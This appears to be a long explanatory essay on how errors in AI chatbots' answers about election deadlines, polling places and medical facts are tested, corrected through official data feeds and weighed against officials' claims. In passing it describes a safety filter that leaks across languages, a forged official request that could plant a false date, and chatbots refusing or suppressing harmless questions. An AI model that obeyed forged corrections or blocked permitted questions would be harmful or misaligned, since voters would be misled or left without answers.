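Rewording a prompt can change a model's output far more than repeating it. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress on a task. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 when the instruction stayed the same and 0.52 when its wording changed. But the balance depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) found that the choice of prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality and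 repetition only 11%. For fluency, the prompt explained 4% and repetition 34%. The clerk therefore needs to try many wordings and include some repeats.

A patch can work in one language and largely fail in another. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot had a filter that blocked questions about elections. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested it in ten languages and found that it blocked 93% of English prompts about the European Parliament election but only 23% of Greek ones, so someone testing only in English would have thought the patch nearly complete.

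### Twenty-five phrasings, eight runs each

Suppose the clerk tests 25 phrasings of the deadline question eight times each and sees no wrong date. These 200 runs are not independent, because runs of one phrasing resemble each other. If "voter reg deadline harrison co" leads the app to the newspaper's old guide once, it will probably do so again. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore higher than the 3/200, or 1.5%, that the rule of three gives for 200 independent runs.

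Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of all variation that lies between phrasings rather than between runs of the same phrasing. When ρ is 0, the runs are independent, and when it is 1, a phrasing always gets the same result. If 5% of all answers are wrong and ρ is 0.5, a phrasing that has just failed has a 52.5% chance of failing again on the next run (0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95).

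The design effect shows how much information the resemblance costs. With *m* runs of each phrasing, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.5 = 4.5.

Dividing 200 by 4.5 leaves about 44 effective runs, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3/44, or 6.8%. That is above the 6% of wrong answers in the clerk's first test, so on this calculation, finding no wrong answers wouldn't quite rule out that the app is as bad as before.

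Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that calculating such a limit from effective runs gives only a first approximation. A beta-binomial model, which lets each phrasing have its own error rate, is more exact. The table shows the limit calculated both ways for ρ = 0.5.

| Phrasings × runs | Total runs | Effective runs | Limit from effective runs | Limit from beta-binomial model |
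|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 8 | 200 | 44 | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| 25 × 16 | 400 | 47 | 6.4% | 3.5% |
| 50 × 8 | 400 | 89 | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| 100 × 2 | 200 | 133 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The approximation gives too high a limit for 25 phrasings, but in both columns, adding phrasings lowers the limit more than adding repeats does. Doubling the number of phrasings halves the limit, while doubling the number of repeats lowers it by at most a fifth.

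The value of ρ is partly a guess, because a test without errors contains no information about how errors cluster. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On their balanced set of questions, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, asked four models with web search questions such as who is the best estate agent in Warsaw, and collected 2,400 answers. Because ρ was 0.258, these held as much information as 407 independent answers. He pooled the four models' answers to each question, which probably makes ρ lower than it would be for one product. For the clerk's 25 phrasings, the effective-run limit is 4.2% if ρ is 0.258 and 11.3% if it is 0.93.

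Translations don't fully count as new phrasings either. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats a question and its translations as one cluster. Collecting questions from Spanish-speaking voters is better than translating the English list.

### When old errors return

A fix that passes every check can still fail later, when the company releases a new model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied answers that were right in one version and wrong in the next. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 named the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, every update they tested lost at least 5.7% of the answers the old version had got right. They looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, but none worked best for every task and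 update, so there is no good substitute for asking the questions again after each update.

Those were small open models. A recent commercial update did better in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which had models judge whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash got wrong 2.3% of the judgments that Gemini 3.7 Flash had got right, though another prompt generally led to much higher losses across the models tested. If corrected facts were lost at the same 2.3% rate, an election office with 40 corrected answers would have about a 60% chance of losing at least one at each update.

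That rate may not apply to other corrections, because whether a correction lasts depends partly on how it was made. A pinned page in the search results, for example, is more likely to survive a change of model than a line in the old model's system prompt.

The clerk also can't rely on release announcements to know when to retest. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The answers shifted abruptly and lastingly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. Only the October shift, in GPT-4o, matched a known update, so a tester who waited for news of an update would have missed the other two. Most of the changes were mild, such as a refusal in slightly different words, so they don't prove that factual errors came back.

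Copilot's election block changed much more. When Stanusch and colleagues repeated part of their test three months later, the share of blocked prompts had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. They found the change by chance.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of questions, to catch old errors, and a fresh set, to catch failures the permanent set doesn't cover. For Maria's deadline, the clerk could run ten permanent questions every day until 19 October. A medical society checking a corrected blood test range could run its permanent set monthly and the full acceptance test after each model release.

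### Google's format change in February 2026

A single retest can easily mislead, as the dates in States United's study show. From 28 to 30 January, Google's AI answers to election questions in a private browser window averaged 224.5 words. On or around 2 February, many shrank to a nine-word line above a list of links. The summaries returned from 10 to 12 February and again on the 19th, but each time the lists of links then came back.

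Suppose an election office had complained in January about a wrong date in one of those summaries. An employee who checked on 3 February might have found only links and closed the complaint. On 11 February the summary could have reappeared with the same wrong date. An employee who retested on 20 February might have closed the complaint again.

Counting false statements would have missed this change, because States United found none before or after it. *RADE* has a simple statistic that would have caught it, the share of questions for which the type of outcome changes between two versions:

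*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with question *x*, such as answer or refuse. If the clerk counts "links only" as another type, and 30 of her 40 permanent questions go from a written answer to links, *D* is 75%. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since the new outcomes may be better, but the questions that changed are the ones for her to look at. If the app goes from answering "19 October" back to "4 October", *D* stays at zero because both outcomes are answers, so she still has to check the dates.

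The change also seems to have been uneven, since questions on other subjects still got written summaries in spot checks on the same days. An office that used a few general questions to check whether Google's summaries were working would have missed the change.

### What an outsider can't see

The clerk can't tell which version produced an answer unless the product shows it, and a version name doesn't reflect changes to the system prompt, search or filters. Testing through an API can make it even harder to know which setup is being tested. Żatuchin's first 600 requests to OpenAI went through a connection that didn't support web search for that model, so he had to collect all 600 answers again.

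Companies also often release a change to some users before others. If a patch has reached 80% of accounts, a clerk who tests from one account may see the right date in all 200 runs while a fifth of voters still get the wrong one. Even if five employees test from separate accounts, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five have the patch.

Personalised answers are just as hard to rule out. States United couldn't tell whether browsing history affected the answers its election-skeptic account got, because it collected all those answers after the format change began.

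To make a fix verifiable, a deployer would have to disclose:

- when it made the change, and to which layer
- which products, languages and places the change covers, and what share of users have it
- whether the system now gives the right answer or none, and when any suppression will end
- an identifier with each answer that changes whenever the model, prompt, search or filters do
- the results of its own tests before and after the change, and after each later release

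Deployers have a fair reason to keep filters against abuse secret, because details of a filter can help people get around it. They may give the same reason for withholding details of a filter that stops a system from misstating a date in a public law, but the reason is weak in that case.

The test results need enough detail for someone else to calculate an error rate. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, took five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers can't work out how often a user would get one. For Maria's deadline, the company would need to publish how many times it ran each phrasing and how many of those runs gave a wrong date.

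## Supplying correct data before the question is asked

After a report and several rounds of tests, the clerk may have one date corrected in one app. She would have to repeat the process with every other company, and again whenever a rule or polling place changes. The alternative is an authoritative data feed, which an AI system consults before it answers. The feed contains machine-readable facts compiled from the bodies responsible for them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all announced feeds for the 2026 midterms, supplied by the nonprofit Democracy Works.

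Data feeds should reduce errors, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. The closest evidence comes from science, where one AI search tool cited 18 of 21 retracted papers before its makers added better retraction data, and 5 afterwards.

### From the county office to a chatbot's answer

Suppose Maria registered in time and expects to vote at Elm Street School. On Thursday 29 October, five days before the election, a burst pipe closes the school and the county moves her polling place to a fire station. Democracy Works runs the Voting Information Project, which election officials, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Google set up in 2008 to get this kind of information to websites and apps. The new address can be delayed or lost at each of these steps:

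1. The county records the change and passes it to the state. Participation in the project is voluntary. According to Democracy Works' *Voting Information Project*, more than 40 states take part, along with the District of Columbia and dozens of local offices. In any other state, the news may go no further unless the county has joined by itself.
2. The state exports its data and uploads the file. States usually did this about 45 days before an election, either by hand or automatically, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2017). This year that would have been 19 September, when the school was still dry. A state that uploads by hand has to remember to do it again.
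3. Software checks the file for faults such as a missing ZIP code. If the county left out the fire station's ZIP code, someone may have to correct the entry first.
4. The election office approves the processed data. On the last Friday before an election, the person who does this may have other things to do.
5. Democracy Works publishes the data. Voting Information Project's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts first publication at about two to three weeks before an election, so a voter who asks in September may find no polling place in the data. Officials can update it after that, and Democracy Works promises that updates appear instantly wherever the data does. But a deployer that keeps its own copy will show the school until it refreshes that copy.
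6. The chatbot consults the feed, matches Maria's address to a polling place and writes the answer. It may have only the name of her town, or it may answer from an old web page without consulting the feed at all.

Nobody seems to have published how long it takes for a change in a voting location to reach an AI system's answers. The delay matters because there are so many locations to track. Democracy Works published 230,295 Election Day voting locations in 2024, and if one in 500 moved in the final week, that would be about 460 changes.

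Even a perfect feed changes only later answers. If Maria asked on Wednesday and wrote down the school, the chatbot won't contact her on Thursday about the pipe, so the county still needs a sign on the school door.

If Democracy Works enters the wrong street number for the fire station, the error may appear in several companies' products, though one correction can then reach all of them. According to Democracy Works' *Protecting Voters in the Era of Generative AI*, the Elections API, the Democracy Works product that AI companies use, always returns a link to a page where people can see the source of the data and report a problem. This gives the clerk a better way to report the error than a thumbs-down button, but voters can use the page only if the chatbot shows them the link.

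### What the companies built in 2026

Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes three ways to use its data. A platform can answer from it directly, send the voter to a reliable page such as TurboVote, or do some of each. By the end of October all three companies had announced more than one kind of protection:

| Design | Products | Protects against | Leaves wrong |
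|---|---|---|---|
| Official data in the written answer | ChatGPT; Claude, planned for late October | Old web pages and outdated training text | Mistakes in the data, and answers written without it |
| Live vote counts from the Associated Press (AP) | ChatGPT, Google's AI products | Invented or outdated tallies on election night | Races outside the count, and questions about past elections |
| Banner outside the generated text | Claude | Having nowhere reliable to check | The answer itself |
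| Official links and interactive tools | Google's AI products | Having nowhere reliable to check, and some wrong facts if the voter uses the tool | Mistakes in the text beside them |

OpenAI announced its Democracy Works integration in May and reported on 20 October that it was live in the United States "across languages", with links to official sources in the answers. The October report came a day after Maria's deadline and more than two weeks after registration closed in states that still have a 30-day rule. The integration may have gone live somewhat earlier, but voters who asked about registration during the summer didn't benefit from it.

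Luis Lozada, who runs Democracy Works, argues for this design in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026). He says data taken from the responsible jurisdiction is less exposed to websites that have changed a fact or left out its context. In Maria's original problem, the app found a newspaper's old guide. With the feed, it would have had the right date without searching the web.

The data covers only elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works (2026). A council election in a village of 3,000 may therefore be missing, although residents can still get information about federal elections.

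OpenAI's announcement covers how to vote but doesn't mention candidates, the subject of ChatGPT's least complete answers in States United's test. States United found that ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for those questions, linking to it an average of 5.61 times per answer about a governor's race. Democracy Works has ballot information, so OpenAI could extend the integration to candidates, but it doesn't seem to have announced this.

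The AP licence runs from May 2026 through the 2028 general election and covers national races, state races and local races in major American cities, according to Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026), which reprints the AP's announcement. ChatGPT shows the counts after polls close, but they aren't certified results, for which OpenAI defers to election officials. Live counts also don't answer questions about past elections, such as the 2020 result, which AI Mode had trouble with.

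According to Bernard, the sample version of Claude's TurboVote banner warns that Claude's information may be out of date. But voters have to click through to TurboVote for the right answer, and Democracy Works cites research that people rarely click on source links after reading an AI summary. Democracy Works has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the data for answering voters directly, though it also runs TurboVote.

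On 14 October Anthropic announced that Claude would keep the banner and, later that month, also start answering from Democracy Works data, with replies tailored to the user's state (EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026)). The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) describes the answers as coming directly from the database. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the day it switched this on.

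The change applies to Claude.ai, Anthropic's own app. If the county library had built its chatbot on Claude through the API, it would need its own connection to the data. The library could get polling places free from Google's public Civic Information API, which carries the same location data (Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026)). For deadlines and identification rules, it would probably have to ask Democracy Works for a price.

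During the year, Google moved from linking to official resources towards showing voting information itself. Its June election statement still emphasised direct links, but in September Richardson announced interactive tools in AI Mode, AI Overviews and the Gemini app, with polling locations and registration deadlines from state and local governments and Democracy Works. Unless Google also makes the model write from the same data, Maria can see the fire station listed as her polling place in the tool while the school still appears in the paragraph above it.

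Companies can also drop these integrations. Perplexity opened an election hub in November 2024 with data from the AP and Democracy Works. The hub had 4 million page views in two days, but it was no longer active by June 2026.

### Why nobody knows how much a feed helps

To isolate a feed's effect, a tester would ask the same model the same questions in the same week, with the feed on for half the runs and off for the other half. Everything else, including the system prompt and web search, would have to stay the same. If 12% of answers were wrong without the feed and 6% with it, each half would need about 350 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. OpenAI could collect that many in an afternoon, but outsiders can't run this test because they can't switch the feed off.

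No company seems to have published such a test. The public studies compare products, which differ in their models, searches, prompts and filters as well as their data. ChatGPT made fewer errors than Claude in Gardner's October analysis, but OpenAI's feed may not be the reason. ChatGPT was also ahead in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June test, before either company had put Democracy Works data into its answers. Many of the 151,872 answers in the October analysis were also probably older than the feed, because the analysis came out only six days after OpenAI reported that the feed was live.

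Its list of products wouldn't allow a clean comparison even with later data. Of the seven, ChatGPT, Claude and the three Google products had access to Democracy Works data or were about to get it. Only Copilot and Perplexity had no newly announced feed, and they differ from the other five in many other ways.

An outsider could better estimate the feed's effect by testing a product before and after a launch and comparing its change in error rate with that of a product that had no launch. If ChatGPT's error rate fell from 12% to 5% while Copilot's fell from 20% to 18%, the outsider would attribute about five of the seven points to the feed. This assumes that nothing else changed in ChatGPT during those weeks, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot just before an election.

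A Stanford team has come closer to testing the idea behind a feed by building an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. The team tested the guide in 2024 with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Users rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. But these ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because voters often can't recognise a wrong answer.

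The team is now working with VoteMate, a nonprofit whose AI assistant uses Democracy Works data. If that assistant outperforms ordinary chatbots, the result will help voters choose between them. But it won't show whether the data feed is the reason unless the researchers also test the assistant without it.

### What an office can publish by itself

An election office or health body doesn't need a partnership to make its facts easier to find and copy. The clerk could do most of the following in a day:

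- Keep the current deadline on one page whose web address stays the same for every election, so that old links lead to the new date.
- Show when the office last checked the page, and state which election it covers.
- Put the question in a voter's words and the full answer directly below it, including the rule about receipt.
- Delete old pages and PDFs or redirect them to the current page.
- Correct the Spanish page at the same time as the English one.

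She could also add structured markup, which means labels in the page's code that identify each item for software. Schema.org, the shared vocabulary for this markup, has labels for the date a page was last changed, the time and place of an event, and the "normal range" of a medical test. A health body should be careful with the "normal range" label, because a single range without the patient's age and sex or the laboratory's method would repeat the fault the British Liver Trust found in Google's summaries.

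The evidence that supplying correct data changes AI answers is limited, and it is stronger for plain text than for markup. After the MS Society published a page answering the exact question Google's AI had got wrong, the AI summary became accurate. This is one case without a control, but it fits an experiment in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), which gave models conflicting web pages and found that a page's relevance to the question mattered a great deal, while scientific references and a neutral tone mattered little. An election office may therefore gain more from wording its pages the way voters ask their questions than from making them look official.

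Style may matter more to whether an AI system cites a page at all. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2023), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues found that changes such as adding quotations and statistics could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. They measured the prominence of sources, not the accuracy of the answers, and a page with the old deadline could use the same techniques.

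Google tells website owners that they need no special markup or AI files to appear in AI Overviews or AI Mode. Software that reduces a page to plain text may also discard markup before the text reaches the model. Markup does no harm, but the date must also appear in the visible text.

Democracy Works publishes a file about itself for AI systems to read, but such files can quickly become outdated. Democracy Works last updated its file in February 2026, so the file lists Anthropic and Perplexity as AI partners but not OpenAI, which joined in May. Democracy Works also uses the file to ask AI systems to emphasise that it is nonpartisan. That may well be true, but any organisation can make the same request about itself, so developers have good reason not to follow these files automatically.

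A larger body can offer its own public interface for software, as the US National Library of Medicine does for medicine labels through DailyMed. A chatbot connected to DailyMed could fetch the label before it stated a dose, which is the condition Anthropic's prompt for Haiku 4.5 sets for children's medicines. But the deployer has to build that connection, and a county with one part-time web editor is unlikely to persuade OpenAI to build one. This is the main practical reason for an intermediary. The United States has some 10,000 election jurisdictions, which publish their rules in different ways, and a company would rather connect to one supplier than to all of them.

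However, the intermediary can't control the final answer. Democracy Works' *Integrating Election Data into Generative AI Tools* introduces a 40-page guide that describes what good answers look like and lets developers choose how to produce them.

### Retracted papers as a test

Science is a good test of whether AI systems use machine-readable corrections, because few fields label their errors so well. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally marks the paper's page and publishes a notice. The paper keeps its DOI, a permanent identifier that software can look up. The Retraction Watch database lists tens of thousands of retractions, and since 2023 it has been free to download from Crossref, which registers most of these DOIs.

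The labels had little effect on a model that didn't look them up. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to assess the quality of 217 papers 30 times each. All the papers had attracted a lot of online attention and had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers got fairly high scores.

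The team then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered yes, or close to it, about two-thirds of the time. At least one of those claims had been known to be false for more than a decade. So waiting for corrections to reach the training text isn't dependable, although this model was small even in 2025 and current ones may do better.

Tools that search the scientific literature could more easily have checked for retractions, but in mid-2025 they mostly didn't. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that when four such tools were tested with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging, none noted the retractions.

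| Tool | Retracted papers cited, June 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 of 21 | Not reported |
| Perplexity | 11 of 21 | Not reported |
| Elicit | 5 of 21 | Not reported |

Between the two tests, Consensus began using retraction data from several sources, including publishers and Retraction Watch. The share of the 21 retracted papers that it cited fell from 86% to 24%. Even with so few papers, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The company may have made other changes that summer, and the other tools weren't retested, but this is the clearest published sign that connecting a tool to a list of corrections changes what it cites.

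The five papers that remained show why a list isn't a complete fix. Publishers label problems inconsistently, using "retraction", "correction" or "expression of concern", and copies of a paper on other websites may have no label at all. The clerk has the same problem with the newspaper's guide, because her new page doesn't add a warning to the old rule there.

### What happened to ClaimReview

ClaimReview was an attempt to attach such warnings to false claims anywhere on the web. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre, developed the markup with Google and Schema.org in 2015. A fact-checker uses it to label an article with the claim, who made it, the verdict and a link to the full check. For Maria's error, the claim would be "Registration in Harrison County closed on 4 October", and the verdict would be "False".

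For years, Google used these labels to show verdicts in its search results. In June 2025 it announced that it would stop, as part of a simplification that removed several little-used features. Ordinary searchers no longer see the verdicts, but Google still uses the labels in Fact Check Explorer, a separate search tool for fact-checks.

No large chatbot company seems to have announced that it checks answers against ClaimReview, and nobody seems to have tested whether adding the markup changes an AI answer. An election office that already publishes fact-checks can keep the markup with little effort, but the clerk would probably accomplish more by spending an hour getting the deadline into Democracy Works' data.

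## Deciding whether the authority is right

The clerk is right about Maria's deadline, but the company behind ExampleChat shouldn't change an answer just because an official asks. Someone with a forged email could get ExampleChat to tell a whole county that registration closes two weeks early, and a real health agency can publish a claim that the evidence doesn't support. A deployer can reasonably defer to an office on matters the office has the power to decide, but it should ask for evidence on anything else. American law allows an election office to report an error, as long as it doesn't threaten the company.

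### Six checks

An employee who receives the clerk's report could work through six checks. (A binding order from a court or regulator is different, since the company has to obey it or appeal.)

1. Confirm the sender's identity. The employee phones the county on a number from the state's own directory, because a forger would put a false number in the email.
2. Identify the kind of claim. A public body settles a filing deadline by deciding it. Whether a vaccine causes a disease is a finding about the world, and a ranking of presidents is a judgement.
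3. Check the sender's competence over that claim. The county can move a polling place, but only the legislature can change the registration deadline, and neither has special knowledge of blood tests.
4. Look for a conflict of interest. The official may be a candidate, a party to a lawsuit or the subject of the answer. A conflict doesn't make the correction wrong, but the employee should then want better evidence.
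5. Seek a second source that didn't copy the first. If Democracy Works agrees with the clerk, that may only mean that she supplied the date. The text of the new law is a better check.
6. Record the reason, with the date and the sources, so that a colleague can reverse the decision if the law changes.

How much the sender's word should count depends mostly on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example | What makes it true | Weight of the office's word |
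|---|---|---|---|
| Decided fact | A filing deadline | A decision by a body with the power to make it | Nearly decisive, within that power |
| Finding | Whether a vaccine causes a disease | Evidence that others can check | As much as its evidence and methods deserve |
| Judgement | How to rank presidents | No agreed test | No more than anyone else's argument |

Some complaints involve both a decided fact and a finding. The range a laboratory prints for a blood test is a decided fact, but whether a result outside that range means illness is a finding.

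### Why defer on a deadline

Suppose the employee finds ten web pages that give the deadline as 4 October and one email from the clerk that gives it as 19 October. The agreement among the ten pages counts for very little, because the legislature sets the deadline, and when it changed the rule, every older page became wrong. Agreement might count for more if the question were about a disease, where the answer doesn't depend on anyone's decision.

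The clerk is also likely to hear of a change before anyone who writes about it, and she decides what happens to Maria's form. If her office accepts forms until the 19th, giving Maria an earlier date misleads her, even if the office has arguably misread the statute. Voters and candidates can go to court if the office is wrong, but they have no comparable way to challenge a chatbot that replaces the official date with its own reading of the law.

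Because officials can lie, it matters that the argument for deference covers only decisions within an office's powers. A partisan clerk could announce an early registration deadline to keep the other party's supporters off the rolls. But a county clerk can't shorten a deadline that the legislature set, and an employee who reads the statute would catch her. ExampleChat should then give the legal date, warn that the county is giving a different one, and send voters to the state election office. Checking the statute is less useful for a polling place, because the county chooses it and the statute doesn't list it.

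Litigation is a harder case. Suppose a political party sues to restore the 30-day rule. On 13 October a trial judge rules in its favour, and on the 15th an appeals court suspends the ruling while it considers the case. Court orders bind the clerk, so registration is open on the 12th, closed on the 14th and open again on the 16th. If Maria asks on the 14th, "Registration has closed" would be correct, but she would miss the vote if she didn't check again.

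The answer should give a date, mention the lawsuit, and suggest that the person asking send the form anyway, since that costs only a stamp. The clerk may well be the defendant in the lawsuit. The AI should still defer to the clerk's account of which forms the office is accepting today, but not to her prediction that she will win. Deployers have reason to prepare for such disputes, since all six models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test missed a 2025 court ruling on Pennsylvania's mail ballots.

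An official page that is out of date is easier to deal with in principle. If the county's Spanish page still gives 4 October, it only records an old decision, and the employee should follow the new decision. Software that pins the county's pages can't tell on its own that a page is out of date. The company could have a program compare the county's two pages with the state's list every morning and alert an employee when they differ. The employee would then have to phone the county, because the newer page isn't always right.

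### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said on its website that researchers had found no link between vaccine ingredients and autism. New text replaced that statement on 19 November 2025. *CDC website changed to include false claims that link autism and vaccines* (Goodman, 2025) reports that the page now describes "vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim not based on evidence, on the grounds that studies haven't ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism.

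The page also argues that health authorities have ignored studies that support a link. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, presented the change as part of an effort to keep public information in line with ongoing research. HHS is also assessing possible causes of autism.

HealthDay, however, points to dozens of studies over three decades that found no evidence of a link between vaccines and autism, including a large Danish study from 2019. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the new page cites no new research. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, told Goodman that the wording is a common tactic for casting doubt on vaccines, since no study can prove a negative of this kind.

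"Not ruled out" is true of every harm that researchers have looked for and failed to find, so a parent learns almost nothing about vaccines from the phrase. The clerk's tests of ExampleChat have the same limit, since no number of clean runs can prove that the error rate is zero.

A deployer that checked only the sender's identity and field would have accepted the new text, because the page is genuine and vaccine safety is the CDC's business, but the other checks give reasons to doubt it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who runs HHS, had claimed for years before taking the job that vaccines were linked to autism. Several CDC officials told CBS News, for *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*, that political appointees at HHS had made the change without involving the relevant staff. A check against a second source would also have found a conflict, since HealthDay reported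 that other CDC and Food and Drug Administration pages still stated that vaccines aren't linked to autism. A health agency's findings deserve deference because of its scientists' work, so a change that bypassed those scientists deserves much less.

There seems to be no public test comparing chatbots' answers before and after the change. What the models learned in training probably protected them to some extent, since the training text contains decades of articles reporting no link. Retrieval is the greater risk. Ranking official sites first is a good remedy for Maria's deadline, but a system that does this could have started using the new text as soon as it refreshed its copy of the page.

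Even then, the answer might have depended on which lines of the page the model received. The page's old heading, "vaccines do not cause autism", now contradicts the text below it. The heading remained only because of an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee.

A sensible patch would keep the well-supported answer and mention that the CDC changed its page without new research. Presenting the two sides as equal could do real harm. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that 63% of American adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, and that most people are uncertain about false claims rather than firmly convinced of them.

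### Trump's ranking and Modi's label

In July 2025, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey demanded records from AI companies over their chatbots' answers to the prompt "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." According to Bailey, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini ranked Donald Trump last, even though he had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. Bailey argued that companies that advertise neutral chatbots but deliver biased ones may be deceiving consumers.

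JTA's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism, Missouri's top lawyer threatens* reports that the chatbots, for their part, cited Trump's use of the antisemitic slur "shylock" in a speech and his dinner with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. Anyone can check these facts and the facts about the embassy, but the ranking depends on how much weight each fact gets, which no official can settle. A deployer shouldn't move Trump up because an attorney general asked, but it could correct any false fact in the answer and explain the criteria behind the ranking, or decline to rank presidents at all.

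Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treats Bailey's letters as part of a campaign to pressure companies to censor AI models more. Bailey also accused chatbots of getting dates from America's founding wrong. That would be an ordinary factual error, but his announcement gives no example that a company could correct. He left office that September, and no lawsuit over the rankings seems to have followed.

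India's government had a similar dispute with Google in February 2024. When a user asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way and mentioned his party's Hindu nationalism and crackdown on dissent, according to Scroll.in. A journalist complained that Gemini gave no clear answer to the same question about Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke India's internet rules and several provisions of its criminal code, PTI reported.

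Whether Modi is a fascist is a judgement, and Chandrasekhar was serving in Modi's government with a general election two months away. But the journalist had a fair point about consistency, and Google could test it by asking its model the same question about thirty leaders and comparing the answers. Google could then have the model treat all the leaders alike without accepting that criticism of Modi is illegal.

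Google responded that Gemini wasn't always reliable on political topics and that it had worked quickly to address the problem. In March the government sent AI platforms an advisory against bias and threats to the electoral process, and required them to report what they had done about it (Internet Governance Project, 2024). It also told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, but dropped that demand two weeks later. Google meanwhile restricted Gemini's answers to election questions in India. The company called this a precaution, so the dispute may not have caused it. Whatever the reason, the restriction suppressed answers and probably blocked some harmless questions about how to vote.

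Uneven treatment can also favour governments. AP's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content. In the study, Claude agreed to write a pamphlet critical of Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. The refusals could come from the training text or from caution about local laws, and they aren't evidence that any government asked for them. A deployer that waits for official complaints won't hear about these refusals, because the governments they favour have no reason to complain.

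### What American law lets officials do

In the United States, the First Amendment allows officials to persuade a company to drop or change someone's speech but not to coerce it. The Supreme Court drew this line in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a distributor lists of books it considered harmful to young people, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited to see whether the distributor had complied. The commission couldn't punish anyone itself, but the Court held that the distributor had reasonably understood its notices as threats.

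The Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to favours. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had allegedly offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if true. It endorsed four questions as useful guides:

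- How is the message worded, and in what tone?
- Does the official have power over the company?
- Did the company take the message as a threat?
- Does the message refer to bad consequences?

No single answer is decisive. (The gun group lost in the end, because an appeals court found in 2025 that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages.)

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled against them six to three because they hadn't shown that the officials were likely to cause them future harm. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts and had often used their own judgement. The case is well known but of limited help here, because the Court didn't decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment.

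The parties settled in March 2026. The *Consent Decree* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars three federal health and security agencies for ten years from threatening five social media platforms over the plaintiffs' posts. The agencies may still give the platforms information and say that a post is wrong. The decree doesn't cover chatbots.

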